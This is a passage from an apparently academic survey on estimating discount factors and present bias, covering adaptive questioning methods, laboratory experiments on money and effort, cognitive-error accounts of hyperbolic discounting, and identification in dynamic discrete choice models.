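The number of questions does not depend on the number of dates, because the analyst searches using only two dates and calculates the weights of the rest from the exponential formula. Without a formula, the analyst has to search separately for the weight at each date. With 1,001 dates, that takes about 10,000 answers for an accuracy of 0.001.

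Chase and Prasad prove that order log(1/ε) questions are enough for any one-parameter family in which the ratio of the weights at some two dates meets two conditions. The ratio must have a finite upper limit, so that the analyst knows where to stop looking for the indifference point. It must also respond enough to the parameter that, for some constant C, any two parameter values differ by at most C times the difference between their ratios. For exponential discounting, D(1)/D(0) = δ meets both conditions, with an upper limit of 1 and C = 1.

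Chase and Prasad write that hyperbolic discounting fits these conditions too, but it does so only if k has an upper limit. The ratio D(1)/D(0) is 1/(1+k), and for two values k and k′ these ratios differ by

|k − k′| / [(1+k)(1+k′)].

The constant C must therefore be at least (1+k)(1+k′), which has no upper limit if k has none. Suppose the analyst has narrowed D(1) to an interval of width 0.0005. If k is near 0.1, this determines k to within about 0.0006, but if k is near 99, it leaves a range of about 5. Using the inverse ratio D(0)/D(1) does not help, because it equals 1 + k, which also has no upper limit. If the analyst knows that k is at most 1, then C = 4, and eleven answers determine k to within 0.001.

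Chase and Prasad search for a single parameter, but a second search extends their method to quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The analyst first finds the immediate amount that the agent likes as much as 100 at date 1. With β = 0.8, δ = 0.95 and linear utility, this amount is 76, which gives βδ = 0.76. The analyst then finds the amount at date 1 that the agent likes as much as 100 at date 2. Here β cancels and the amount is 95, which gives δ = 0.95. Dividing 0.76 by 0.95 gives β = 0.8. If each search starts between 50 and 100, twenty answers in total determine δ to within 0.0005 and β to within 0.001.

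### The cost of wrong answers

Binary search discards half of the interval after every answer, so it cannot recover from a mistake. If the agent with δ = 0.9 wrongly takes the first offer of 75, the analyst then searches only below 0.75 and ends up just under that value. An agent that errs 10 per cent of the time has only a 35 per cent chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly. *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions* (Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues, 2025) traces the inability to recover to the strict division into halves and lets the two parts overlap, which makes the search longer.

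The analyst could ask each question several times and use the majority answer. At this error rate, reaching the right interval with 95 per cent confidence takes seven repetitions of each question, or 70 answers in total. Repetition helps only if the mistakes are independent, and a person who remembers a mistaken answer may repeat it. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) relaxes the independence condition.

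In a better method, the analyst keeps a weight on each of the 1,024 possible intervals and asks the question that splits the total weight in half. The analyst then raises the weights on the side the answer favours and lowers the others. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the first group is multiplied by 1.8 and the second by 0.2. One wrong answer cuts the weight of the true interval to a fifth, but later answers can restore it.

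If the agent errs with probability p, each answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits of information, where H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p). *Noisy Search with Comparative Feedback* (2012) gives roughly log₂n/(1 − H(p)) as the minimum number of questions for a search among n possibilities. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, report a 1974 result by Burnashev and Zigangirov that comes close to this minimum. On average, their method needs at most

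[log₂n + log₂(1/η) + log₂((1−p)/p)] / (1 − H(p))

questions. The table applies this formula to 1,024 intervals and η = 0.05. The formula does not cover an agent that makes no mistakes, so for that case the table gives the log₂1,024 = 10 questions of ordinary binary search.

| Error rate | Bits per answer | Questions, on average at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 33 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 59 |
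| 40% | 0.03 | 513 |

These figures assume the same error rate for every question. But people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value, and binary search converges on such questions. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, model the probability of choosing the better option as 1/(1 + e^(−bv)), where v is the difference in value. For choices between dated payments, they estimated b at about 1.05 per dollar. With that estimate, a person would pick an option worth $5 more 99.5 per cent of the time, but one worth $1 more only 74 per cent.

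Under this model, asking n questions close to the indifference point estimates it with a standard error of about 2/(b√n) dollars. A standard error of 50 cents takes about 15 questions, and one of 5 cents, which corresponds to 0.0005 in δ, takes about 1,500. Halving the error requires four times as many questions, compared with only one more question when answers contain no mistakes.

Gretta and Price study this kind of search without assuming a formula for the mistakes. The analyst looks for an amount at which the agent's probability of waiting is within a margin m of one half, which takes on the order of (log n)/m² questions. An earlier method by Karp and Kleinberg achieves the same order, but its constants are so large that plain repetition needs fewer questions for any realistic n. When n is a billion, repetition needs 2.3 times as many questions as Gretta and Price's algorithm.

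### Unknown utility curvature

Binary search does not remove the error that comes from assuming the wrong utility function. The agent with utility √x and δ = 0.9 is indifferent between 81 now and 100 next period, so an analyst who assumes linear utility still estimates δ as 0.81. Further questions only narrow the interval around that value.

One more search corrects this if u(x) = x^r with unknown r. The analyst looks for the amount y now that the agent likes as much as 81 now plus 100 next period. The agent values the 100 next period as much as another 81 now, so y^r = 2·81^r and y = 81·2^(1/r). For the square-root agent, y is 324, which gives r = 0.5 and δ = 0.81^0.5 = 0.9. If the analyst knows that r is at least 0.4, ten answers locate y to within about 0.3 and r to within about 0.0003.

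Other question formats also provide information about the curvature of utility. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design*, Imai and Camerer (2016) ask people to divide money between an earlier and a later date, and use their previous answers to choose each new budget. Someone with linear utility would normally put everything on one date, so a mixed allocation is evidence of curvature. Toubia and colleagues describe a model that estimates one utility function from choices about both risk and delay, but they assumed linear utility when measuring discounting in their own experiment.

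### Adaptive questionnaires

Psychologists often use a binary search with five questions. In *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population*, participants first chose between 50,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in three weeks. Each answer determined the next delay, which was two years or one day for the second question. A hyperbolic agent with linear utility is indifferent when 1/(1+kt) = 1/2, so k is one divided by the delay at indifference. Five answers distinguish 32 delays between an hour and 25 years, and *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* adds a sixth question to distinguish 64. The delays are spaced roughly logarithmically, so the task measures k with similar relative accuracy over a wide range. But if the first answer is wrong, later answers can't move the estimated delay to the correct side of three weeks.

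Toubia and colleagues' method allows for mistaken answers. It starts from a rough guess about β and the discount rate, updates the guess after each answer, and selects the question that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. To avoid delays, the researchers worked out every possible path through 20 questions in advance, which gave a table of about a million rows. After data collection, a statistical model estimates everyone's parameters together and pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average.

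In an online experiment, Toubia and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people to these 20 questions and 146 to a standard set of 75 choices. The adaptive questionnaire took 2.4 minutes on average, and the standard set took 4.0. Before either task, participants had stated the amounts that would make them indifferent in eight other questions. Both methods predicted these amounts equally well, with a typical error of about $17, which is large for questions about $10, $30 and $100.

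The two methods gave similar average values of β, 0.97 and 0.96, but different average discount rates, equivalent to monthly discount factors of 0.81 for the adaptive questions and 0.90 for the standard ones. People were assigned to the methods at random, so the gap probably comes from the methods rather than the people. The median rates were much closer, so the methods differ mainly in how they treat very impatient people. Both methods predicted equally well, so predictive accuracy does not show which average is right.

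In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020) tested whether adaptive questions give the same result twice. Each question offered a choice between money now and $800 later, and their method set both the delay and the immediate amount, assuming hyperbolic discounting. They compared it with a staircase method, which uses 42 choices to run a separate halving search at each of seven delays. In the table, reliability is the agreement between two sessions on the same visit, where 1 is perfect agreement.

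| Group | Adaptive: highest reliability | Staircase: highest reliability | Adaptive: questions to reach 0.9 | Staircase: questions to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 students, first visit | 0.96 | 0.90 | 7 | more than 42 |
| Same students, a month later | 0.98 | 0.95 | 6 | 39 |
| 35 patients with substance use disorders | 0.97 | 0.89 | 11 | 27 |
| 808 online workers | 0.97 | not tested | 11 | not tested |

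The adaptive estimates were also more precise, with a remaining uncertainty about k of about 13 per cent on the students' first visit, compared with 50 per cent for the staircase. The online workers' estimates were almost as reliable as the students' but much less precise. The analysis left out people whose choices were very inconsistent, including 9 per cent of the online workers, so the method may do less well with an unselected group.

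High reliability does not show that the estimate of k is correct. The estimates in both sessions were based on the same discount family and linear utility, so an agent with square-root utility would get the same wrong k each time. Participants also tended to get similar questions in both sessions, so some may have repeated their answers from memory.

The method needs an upper limit on k. Ahn and colleagues first set it at 0.1, but some patients' estimates reached that limit, so they raised it to 1 for the remaining patients, none of whose estimates reached it. The most informative questions are also the hardest to answer, and a long run of them can tire or frustrate people, so Ahn and colleagues mixed in some easy ones.

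Adaptive questions can also reward dishonesty if the analyst pays the agent according to one randomly chosen answer. In the ten-question search from 0.5 to 1, if an agent with δ = 0.6 answers honestly, the immediate offers fall towards 60 and its average payoff is worth about 62 now. If it pretends to prefer waiting on the first question and is honest afterwards, the later offers stay above 75 and the average rises to 76. The analyst would then report a δ of about 0.75. Toubia and colleagues describe a remedy in which the analyst picks the paid question in advance from all possible questions and asks it at the end if it has not come up.

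Larger and longer studies also support using adaptive questions. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a representative survey of 2,000 Americans in which adaptive estimates of risk and time preferences were more stable over time and quicker to collect than those from established methods. In the paper's simulations, the adaptive estimates were about twice as accurate. In *Rapid and reliable computational markers of decision-making for predicting daily smoking behavior* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 79 smokers answered 20 adaptive questions a day on their phones during a five-to-six-week programme to quit. Lower discount rates helped predict who had stopped smoking by the end.

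Recent work in machine learning replaces the table of question paths with a neural network trained in advance to choose each question. *Step-DAD* (2025) trains such a network to ask 20 questions about hyperbolic discounting, then retrains it partway through the experiment on the answers so far. This method gained more information than a fixed list and still worked well when the experiment ran to 40 questions. *TestBED* (2026), an open-source toolkit for comparing such methods, includes hyperbolic discounting among its test problems.

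Better questions cannot remove the variation caused by changes in the preference itself. In the students' data, agreement between visits a month apart levelled off at about 0.8 within ten adaptive questions, well below the agreement within a visit. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, also found that the same person's discounting varied systematically across repeated measurements. After about ten well-chosen questions, asking more on the same day sharpens the estimate of that day's k, but forecasting next month's choices better requires measuring again on other days.

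## What experiments on people recover

Adaptive questions can narrow down a person's discount factor within minutes, but most are designed on the assumption that utility is linear. Experimental economists have tried to measure the curvature of utility alongside discounting. The annual discount rates they report range from about 10 per cent to well over 100 per cent, and much of that variation comes from the utility function the analyst assumes.

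### Price lists and lotteries

In a multiple price list, a person chooses repeatedly between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, and the reward for waiting rises from row to row. The row where they switch to the later payment gives a range for their discount factor. If someone is indifferent between $19 now and $20 in 35 days, their implied discount rate under linear utility is 71 per cent a year, because the 5 per cent difference compounds more than ten times in a year. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) point out in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* that laboratory estimates above 100 per cent are common, while models of aggregate behaviour imply much lower rates.

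Part of the gap may come from the curvature of utility. To measure it, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, gave Danish adults one list of choices between sooner and later payments and another of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The odds in the lottery list shifted from row to row in favour of the riskier lottery. A person with linear utility switches to the riskier lottery as soon as it has the higher average prize, and a person with more concave utility switches later. If the same utility function governs risk and delay, the lottery choices determine u, and the payment choices then determine δ.

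According to Andreoni and Sprenger, the Danish data give a discount rate of 25.1 per cent a year if utility is assumed to be linear, and 10.1 per cent with the estimated utility function, u(x) = x^0.259.

That figure also depends on what the analyst assumes about the rest of a person's spending. Andersen and colleagues added 118 kroner to each payment, the average daily consumption in Denmark. To see why this matters, take a person who is indifferent between 3,000 kroner now and 3,753 kroner in a year, which is a rate of 25.1 per cent under linear utility. If utility is x^0.259 and the person spends nothing else, the rate is

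(3,753/3,000)^0.259 − 1 = 6.0 per cent.

If the person already spends 118 kroner at each date, only the utility that the payment adds should count, and the rate becomes

(3,871^0.259 − 118^0.259)/(3,118^0.259 − 118^0.259) − 1 = 10.1 per cent.

A modest assumption about money from outside the experiment changes the estimated discount rate by four percentage points. *Discounting Behavior* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2014), a later study of 413 Danes, again allowed for curvature and estimated a rate of 9 per cent under exponential discounting.

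### Dividing money between two dates

A price list makes people take all the money at one date. Andreoni and Sprenger's design, the convex time budget, lets people divide it between two dates, so that their choices also reveal the curvature of their utility. Each of 97 students at the University of California, San Diego, divided 45 budgets of 100 tokens between a sooner and a later payment. A later token was usually worth 20 cents and a sooner one between 10 and 20 cents. The sooner payment came the same day, after one week or after five weeks, and the later payment came 35, 70 or 98 days after that.

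Let R be the later money a person gives up for each extra dollar of sooner money. For a quasi-hyperbolic agent with utility x^r, where r is below 1, the best division satisfies

ln(sooner/later) = −(ln R + k·ln δ + ln β)/(1 − r),

where k is the delay in days and the term ln β appears only if the sooner payment comes today.

An agent with r = 0.9, β = 1 and a discount rate of 30 per cent a year takes $8.51 sooner and $11.05 later when the delay is 35 days and sooner tokens are worth 19 cents. When sooner tokens are worth 16 cents, it takes $2.36 sooner and $17.06 later. An agent with more curved utility would shift less money in response to the same change, so the response to the interest rate identifies r. If the delay then grows from 35 to 98 days, the sooner amount rises from $2.36 to $3.42, and the size of this increase identifies δ. Moving the sooner date from today to next week, with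 the same delay, identifies β.

The students also completed three price lists and two lists of lotteries, so Andreoni and Sprenger could compare the methods on the same people.

| Method | Exponent r | Annual discount rate, linear utility | Annual discount rate, curved utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price lists and lotteries, Danish adults | 0.259 | 25.1% | 10.1% |
| Price lists and lotteries, students (medians) | 0.513 | 137% | 33% |
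| Convex budgets, students | 0.920 | | 30% |

The 137 per cent is a cautious figure, because Andreoni and Sprenger took the most patient value in the range that each price list allowed. Correcting it with the lotteries brings the median close to the estimate from the convex budgets, but the two methods give different results for individuals. A student's curvature in the lotteries had almost no correlation (0.07) with the same student's curvature in the budgets. Curvature from the lotteries also did not predict which students' discounting the price lists had overstated most. Curvature from the budgets predicted this much better, with a correlation of −0.74, but the comparison favours the budgets because the benchmark for δ comes from the same budget choices.

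The correction from lotteries may therefore give a plausible average δ but the wrong δ for most people. It assumes that one function describes both people's attitudes to risk and how they like to spread money over time, and these data give little support to that assumption.

The convex budgets also have weaknesses. In about 70 per cent of all decisions, students put every token on one date, and 36 of the 97 students never divided a budget. Their choices fit linear utility but give little information about exactly how curved utility might be. Outside spending affects the estimates here too. Adding the $7.05 a day that students reported spending lowers the estimate of r from 0.90 to 0.71 and the discount rate from 37 to 25 per cent, but barely changes the estimate of β, from 1.007 to 1.026.

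In the main specification, β was 1.004 with a standard error of 0.002. Students divided the money in almost the same way whether the sooner payment came that day or weeks later. The result surprised Andreoni and Sprenger, who had expected the present bias that earlier studies of money had often found.

### Borrowing, saving and trust in the experimenter

One explanation is that choices about money do not measure time preferences. The discounted-utility model concerns when people consume things, and nobody has to spend a payment on the day it arrives. All but one of the 45 budgets paid more than 20 per cent a year for waiting. On those budgets, a student who can borrow at 20 per cent should put every token on the later date and borrow to pay for anything they want sooner, however impatient they are. Choices over money would then reveal only the rates at which people can borrow and save.

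Few people seem to behave like this. Andreoni and Sprenger could estimate preferences for 86 students, whose median discount rate was 41 per cent, far above the interest rate on an ordinary loan. They also cite two studies in reply to the objection. Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams told participants about outside interest rates and explained how to profit from them, but this made the participants only slightly more patient. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger checked people's credit reports and found that borrowing limits were mostly unrelated to their choices in price lists.

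Many people may instead treat the money in an experiment separately from their other finances, which economists call narrow bracketing. *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* compares this explanation with the borrowing argument. If people ignore their bank balance when they choose, their choices do reflect something other than market rates, but that may be an attitude to the experimenter's payments that has little to do with when they prefer to eat, rest or travel.

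Distrust of the experimenter can also look like present bias. If a participant thinks that a future payment will arrive with probability 0.8, while a payment made today is certain, each delayed payment is worth 0.8·δ^t·u(x), which is the quasi-hyperbolic formula with β = 0.8. An exponential agent with these doubts makes the same choices between single payments as a trusting agent with present bias, so researchers cannot tell the two apart by asking more questions of this kind.

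Andreoni and Sprenger took unusual care to prevent doubts about whether payments would arrive. They recruited only students who lived on campus and sent every payment, including those due the same day, to the students' locked mailboxes. Everyone received $5 at each date whatever they chose, so nobody could save a trip to the bank by taking all the money at once. The students addressed their own envelopes and wrote the amounts they were owed inside the flap. They also received Andreoni's business card, with a promise to have any missing payment delivered by hand. In a separate survey, 97 per cent said they trusted the payments would come.

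These precautions seem to have affected the price-list results as well. Only 14 of 84 students (17 per cent) showed present bias on the lists, compared with 30 to 35 per cent in similar studies. Those studies used the same kind of list, so the payment procedure is a more likely cause of the lower rate than the convex budgets.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) deliberately reintroduced risk in a companion experiment, *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*. When the sooner payment was certain and the later one had an 80 per cent chance of arriving, people favoured the sooner payment. When the researchers halved these chances to 50 and 40 per cent, people moved money to the later date. An agent that maximises discounted expected utility would have divided the money the same way in both cases, because halving both probabilities halves the expected utility of every division. People seem to value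 certainty for its own sake, and since the present is usually the only certain date, this can look like present bias.

The precautions also meant that the earliest payments were slightly delayed. Cheques reached a mailbox by the end of the afternoon, but present bias may appear only when a reward is available immediately. *How Soon is Now?* describes an experiment with 494 people in Kenya that varied this delay by making same-day payments either right after the session or at the close of business. The paper's premise is that such small delays may explain why careful studies of money had found so little present bias.

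### Choices about when to work

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking about something that people cannot borrow or save. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) used tedious computer work. Over seven weeks, participants copied blurred Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. Everyone who finished received the same $100 in the last week, so participants were deciding only when to do the work. Of the 102 students who began, 90 finished, and the main analysis covers the 80 whose answers varied enough to estimate their preferences.

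In week 1, participants divided tasks of each kind between weeks 2 and 3. They divided them again in week 2, on the day the earlier tasks were due. Each time, they chose at five exchange rates, at which each task in week 2 replaced between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in week 3. The computer then drew one decision at random to carry out, with a 90 per cent chance that it would come from week 2. Everyone also had to complete ten tasks of each kind every week, so nobody could avoid logging in.

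In this design, the same person decides about the same two dates on two separate occasions, so the researchers can see whether the person sticks to the original plan. The classic experiments on preference reversals took place in one sitting.

Participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the sooner date when they chose in advance, and 24.1 when they chose on the day. Augenblick and colleagues modelled the unpleasantness of e tasks as (e + 10)^γ, where the 10 represents the compulsory work. They estimated γ at 1.59 and β at 0.888, with a standard error of 0.033 for β. With those values and no other discounting, someone who plans to split 50 tasks evenly would do 21 or 22 on the sooner date and leave the rest for the following week.

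The participants also made choices about money, with immediate cash payments in the laboratory. For these choices, β was 0.974 with all delays included and 0.988 with only three-week delays. The second value is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Since the cash was immediate, the wait for a cheque can't fully explain the low present bias in Andreoni and Sprenger's study.

Choices about money also did not predict choices about work. Across 75 people, the correlation between β for money and β for work was −0.05. When the researchers used data from a second round of work and classified people only as present-biased or not, the correlation was a modest 0.24. Even so, an analyst who measured someone's β from payments would know very little about whether that person puts off work.

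Participants may change their plans even if their preferences stay the same, because they have a busier week than expected or find the tasks more boring than they remembered. To check this, Augenblick and colleagues offered a commitment device in week 4, which let participants raise from 10 to 90 per cent the chance that their advance decision would count. When this was free, 59 per cent accepted. Those who accepted had earlier postponed an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for those who declined. Sophisticated present bias would explain why the people who had postponed more work wanted to restrict themselves, but a busy week would not.

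The demand for commitment was weak, though. When commitment cost 25 cents, 91 per cent preferred to stay flexible, and when the researchers paid people 25 cents to commit, 90 per cent did. The link with earlier behaviour therefore depends on a choice that participants did not care much about.

The random draw may even have hidden some of the present bias. If people value certainty, they are less tempted to postpone a task that might not count. Reddinger (2025) had workers allocate thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the work and once when it was imminent. Present bias was far greater in the condition where the decision was sure to take effect. Experiments that pay for one randomly chosen decision, including most of those described here, may thus underestimate the present bias people show when every decision counts.

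*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely, mainly depending on whether the reward was money or something else. The literature also showed modest selective reporting, with estimates that indicate present bias more likely to be published. Correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards. Among the studies of money, the delay before the supposedly immediate payment influenced the estimates, which supports the concern behind the Kenyan experiment.

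The distinction affects how researchers combine data. Cerrone et al. (2026) note that some studies estimate present bias from people's choices about work at different wages and their predictions of their own future choices. These studies assume that β, and how well people foresee their own present bias, are the same for effort and money. The evidence above makes that assumption hard to defend. If it is wrong, a difference in one parameter is mistaken for a difference in the other.

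### Whether any discount family fits

These estimates all assume the quasi-hyperbolic formula and a particular utility function. Fitting produces values of β and δ even for a person whose choices no such formula can explain. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2017), in *Testable Implications of Quasi-Hyperbolic and Exponential Time Discounting*, asked instead whether some δ and some concave utility function could have produced a person's choices.

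A small example shows how such a test works. Suppose a person has two budgets, each worth $20 at the later date:

- In the first, the dates are today and five weeks from now, and R is 1.25. The person takes $10 today and $7.50 later.
- In the second, the dates are five and ten weeks from now, and R is 1.11. The person takes $6 at the earlier date and $13.33 at the later one.

Let D be the exponential discount factor for five weeks. When the person divides the money optimally, moving a little between the dates gains nothing, so the marginal utility of the sooner amount equals R·D times that of the later amount. In the first budget, the person has more money today than later. If utility is concave, an extra dollar today adds no more utility than an extra dollar later would before discounting, so 1.25·D is at most 1 and D is at most 0.8. In the second budget, the person has less money at the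 earlier date, so by the same reasoning 1.11·D is at least 1 and D is at least 0.9. No exponential agent with concave utility could have made both choices.

A quasi-hyperbolic agent could have made these choices. For the first budget, the condition becomes 1.25·β·D ≤ 1, which holds if D is 0.9 and β is at most 0.89. The test distinguishes the two families without estimating the utility function.

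*New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) gives the general condition for choices to fit exponential discounting with concave utility. The condition links many payments in a chain and counts the dates on each side to identify contradictions that no value of δ can explain. A set of choices fits the model exactly when it contains no such contradiction. The survey also refers to similar conditions for quasi-hyperbolic discounting and for discount functions that are only required to decrease.

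When Echenique and colleagues applied the tests to Andreoni and Sprenger's data, fewer than half of the students passed the one for exponential discounting. Only a few more passed the one for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, even though its extra parameter β can in theory explain many failures of exponential discounting. *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*, the version published in 2020, extends the analysis to a second experiment.

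This result is compatible with an average β close to 1. If few students had present bias, adding β could explain little, and the students who failed must have departed from exponential discounting in other ways. In one set of five budgets, 8 of the 97 students chose more of the earlier payment when the reward for waiting rose. No discount function with positive weights can produce this if utility is concave and summed across dates.

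A strict test also counts a person as inconsistent after a single slip in 45 decisions. Andreoni and Sprenger would have had to move about 25 of the 100 tokens, on average, to make such choices consistent in that set of budgets, so not all of these mistakes were trivial. Even so, many people who fail the test may be close to exponential. In separate work on supermarket scanner data, Gauthier allowed for errors in the recorded prices and found that many consumers behaved consistently with exponential discounting. However, the bounds on δ widen as the permitted error grows.

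Another approach is to choose questions for which the families' predictions differ most. Take a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 and an exponential agent with δ = 0.933, both with linear utility. At a delay of ten periods, both give a payment a weight of 0.5, so questions about that delay cannot separate them. At thirty periods, the hyperbolic agent's weight is 0.25 and the exponential agent's is 0.125. A single choice between 18 now and 100 after thirty periods separates them, because the hyperbolic agent waits and the exponential agent takes the 18.

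In 2016, Daniel Cavagnaro and colleagues ran an adaptive experiment with questions chosen to distinguish between competing discounting models. No single model described everyone well, because different people followed different models. If people do differ in this way, a value of β or k estimated for a whole group averages over people with different formulas and may not describe any of them.

### Hyperbolic choices as mistakes

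Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) suggest in *Complexity and Time* that the apparent shape of discounting comes partly from the difficulty of the task. Working out what a payment in three years is worth today is hard, and people who are unsure may respond too little to the length of the delay.

Suppose a person's true discount factor is 0.95 per period. Because the calculation is difficult, the weight they use is 70 per cent of the correct weight plus 30 per cent of a default of one half. The last column shows the discount factor per period that an analyst would infer from their choices.

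| Delay | Correct weight | Weight used | Inferred discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.950 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| 10 periods | 0.599 | 0.569 | 0.945 |
| 30 periods | 0.215 | 0.300 | 0.961 |

The person seems very impatient over one period and slightly too patient over thirty. An analyst would see a hyperbolic pattern, even though the underlying preference is exponential.

Enke and colleagues report three findings that support this account. People whose choices looked more hyperbolic were less consistent and less certain that they were choosing well. When the researchers made the problems more complex, choices became more hyperbolic. Nearly the same pattern appeared in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. In such a task, participants might state how much they would accept instead of $100 that shrinks by 5 per cent twelve times over, where either amount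 would be paid immediately. Impatience cannot affect the answer, so a hyperbolic pattern there must come from how people handle the calculation.

The first finding is only a correlation, which could arise because impulsive people are also careless. The experiments with added complexity are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the difficulty themselves. The tasks without delay are the most direct evidence, but similar answers could have different causes. A person could rely on a crude rule in the arithmetic task and express real impatience when choosing between delayed payments. Enke and colleagues address this in the first version of their paper, where they report that errors in the arithmetic task strongly predict a person's choices about delayed payments.

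In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber measured how unsure people were about their own decisions. This uncertainty helped explain why discounting is often hyperbolic even when neither payment is immediate. That pattern is hard to explain with the quasi-hyperbolic model, because β cancels from any choice between two future payments.

In the example, the error depends on the length of the delay, so it will look like hyperbolic discounting in any method that compares short delays with long ones, including the questionnaires that estimate k from choices between money now and money later. A method that keeps the delay fixed and moves both payments into the future may avoid this problem. If the person makes the same error about a five-week delay whether it starts today or next month, the error cancels and the estimate of β is unaffected. Andreoni and Sprenger identified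 β in this way, which may be another reason they found no present bias. The first version of the complexity paper reports that ignoring these errors severely inflates estimates of present bias, and *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023) examines which methods are vulnerable to them.

The strongest evidence against extending the account to all present bias comes from the work experiment. Participants faced the same question in weeks 1 and 2, with the same tasks, dates and exchange rates. The arithmetic was equally hard both times, so confusion about it should not have shifted their answers towards postponing the work. People who had merely miscalculated would also have had little reason to ask for a commitment device. Enke and colleagues' claim is about discount rates over money, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

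A person who always leans towards the same default will give the same distorted answers each time. The high reliability that Ahn and colleagues found is therefore a weaker objection than it appears. Random errors alone could not produce it, but the errors in the table are not random.

*How to measure time preferences* compares asking people to choose between payments with matching, in which they state the amount that would make them indifferent. The stated amounts fit the hyperbolic formula better, but the choices better predicted who smoked and who paid off their credit cards. Fit to a family of discount functions is therefore a poor guide to which format is more useful. The choices' predictive success also does not establish that they measure time preferences, since someone who struggles to weigh delayed payments in an experiment may have the same trouble with a credit card bill.

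### Systematic mistakes and the preference behind them

Because of mistakes like these, estimates from noisy choices may not converge to the true preference. Convergence is guaranteed only if the agent usually chooses the better plan from every pair, and the person in the table does not. Offered 90 now or 100 next period, they would wait if they calculated correctly, because the 100 is worth 95 to them. With the weight they actually use, the 100 seems worth only 81.5, so they usually take the 90.

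More data will then make the estimate more precise, but it will converge on a hyperbolic preference that the person does not have. No test on these choices alone can reveal the error, because an agent with a true discount weight of 0.815 would make the same choices. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as answers to the same calculation without a delay.

An economist who regards preferences as only a summary of choices could reply that the hyperbolic ranking is this person's preference. That summary often predicts choices well enough if future questions are equally hard. But if presenting the question differently makes the same person more or less hyperbolic, the summary describes both the person and the questionnaire. Enke and Graeber also find that uncertainty is associated with choices that violate transitivity, which no preference in the usual sense can summarise.

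People are sometimes willing to change their answers. In Enke and Graeber's experiments, those who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely as others to follow expert advice to be more patient. A pension adviser who based a savings plan on such a client's measured discount rate would be relying on choices the client was ready to revise.

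## Inferring discounting from field data on repeated decisions

An analyst with field data has only a record of what people did, such as when a transport manager replaced a bus engine or whether a patient filled a prescription. Unlike an experimenter, who chooses which payments to offer, the analyst does not know the payoffs and has to infer them along with the discount factor. Each decision also changes the situation the person faces when making the next one.

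### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists analyse such records with dynamic discrete choice models. At each date the agent is in some state x, such as the mileage of a bus, and takes one of a few actions. Action a gives the payoff u_a(x) plus a random shock that only the agent sees. The action also affects the probability of each state at the next date. The agent knows these probabilities and picks the action with the highest sum of current payoff, shock and expected discounted future payoffs.

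The shocks explain why an agent may act differently on two occasions in the same state. Analysts usually assume that they follow the type I extreme value distribution, which gives a simple formula. If the agent takes action 1 with probability p₁(x) and a reference action with probability p₀(x), then

ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) = u₁(x) − u₀(x) + δ·[W₁(x) − W₀(x)],

where W₁(x) and W₀(x) are the expected values of the agent's situation at the next date after each action. With enough data, the analyst knows the left side, called the log odds, and the probabilities of moving between states. Choices depend only on differences between payoffs, so analysts usually set the payoff of the reference action to zero in every state. Choice data alone cannot refute this convention, although it can affect predictions about how the agent would respond to a new policy.

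### Every discount factor fits the choices

In a simple example, each firm starts with a new machine and chooses at dates 0 and 1 whether to run it or rest it. Resting pays zero. Running the machine at date 0 leaves it worn at date 1, while resting it keeps it new. An analyst observes that at date 1 firms run new machines 80 per cent of the time and worn ones 50 per cent. At date 0, when all the machines are new, firms run them 64 per cent of the time.

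There is no future after date 1, so the log odds at that date equal the payoffs from running: ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 for a new machine and 0 for a worn one. Under the assumed distribution, having a machine at date 1 is worth −ln p₀ before the shocks arrive, where p₀ is the probability of resting it. That makes a new machine worth 1.609 and a worn one 0.693, so running the machine at date 0 costs the firm 0.916 at date 1. The log odds at date 0 are ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575, which gives

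0.575 = u − 0.916δ, or u = 0.575 + 0.916δ,

where u is the payoff from running the machine at date 0. If δ is 0, u is 0.58. If δ is 0.5, u is 1.03, and if δ is 0.9, u is 1.40. In every case the firm runs its machine 64 per cent of the time. A firm that ignores the future and earns little today behaves just like a patient firm that earns a lot.

John Rust showed in 1994 that observed choices alone generally cannot identify the discount factor δ, and in 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out how many further assumptions are needed to identify it. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord, gives a short version of the argument. For any δ, the choice probabilities determine the value of being in each state. Subtracting the discounted future value from the log odds of each action then gives one payoff for each action and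 state, and these payoffs reproduce the observed choices perfectly. Observing more states does not help, because each adds its own unknown payoffs.

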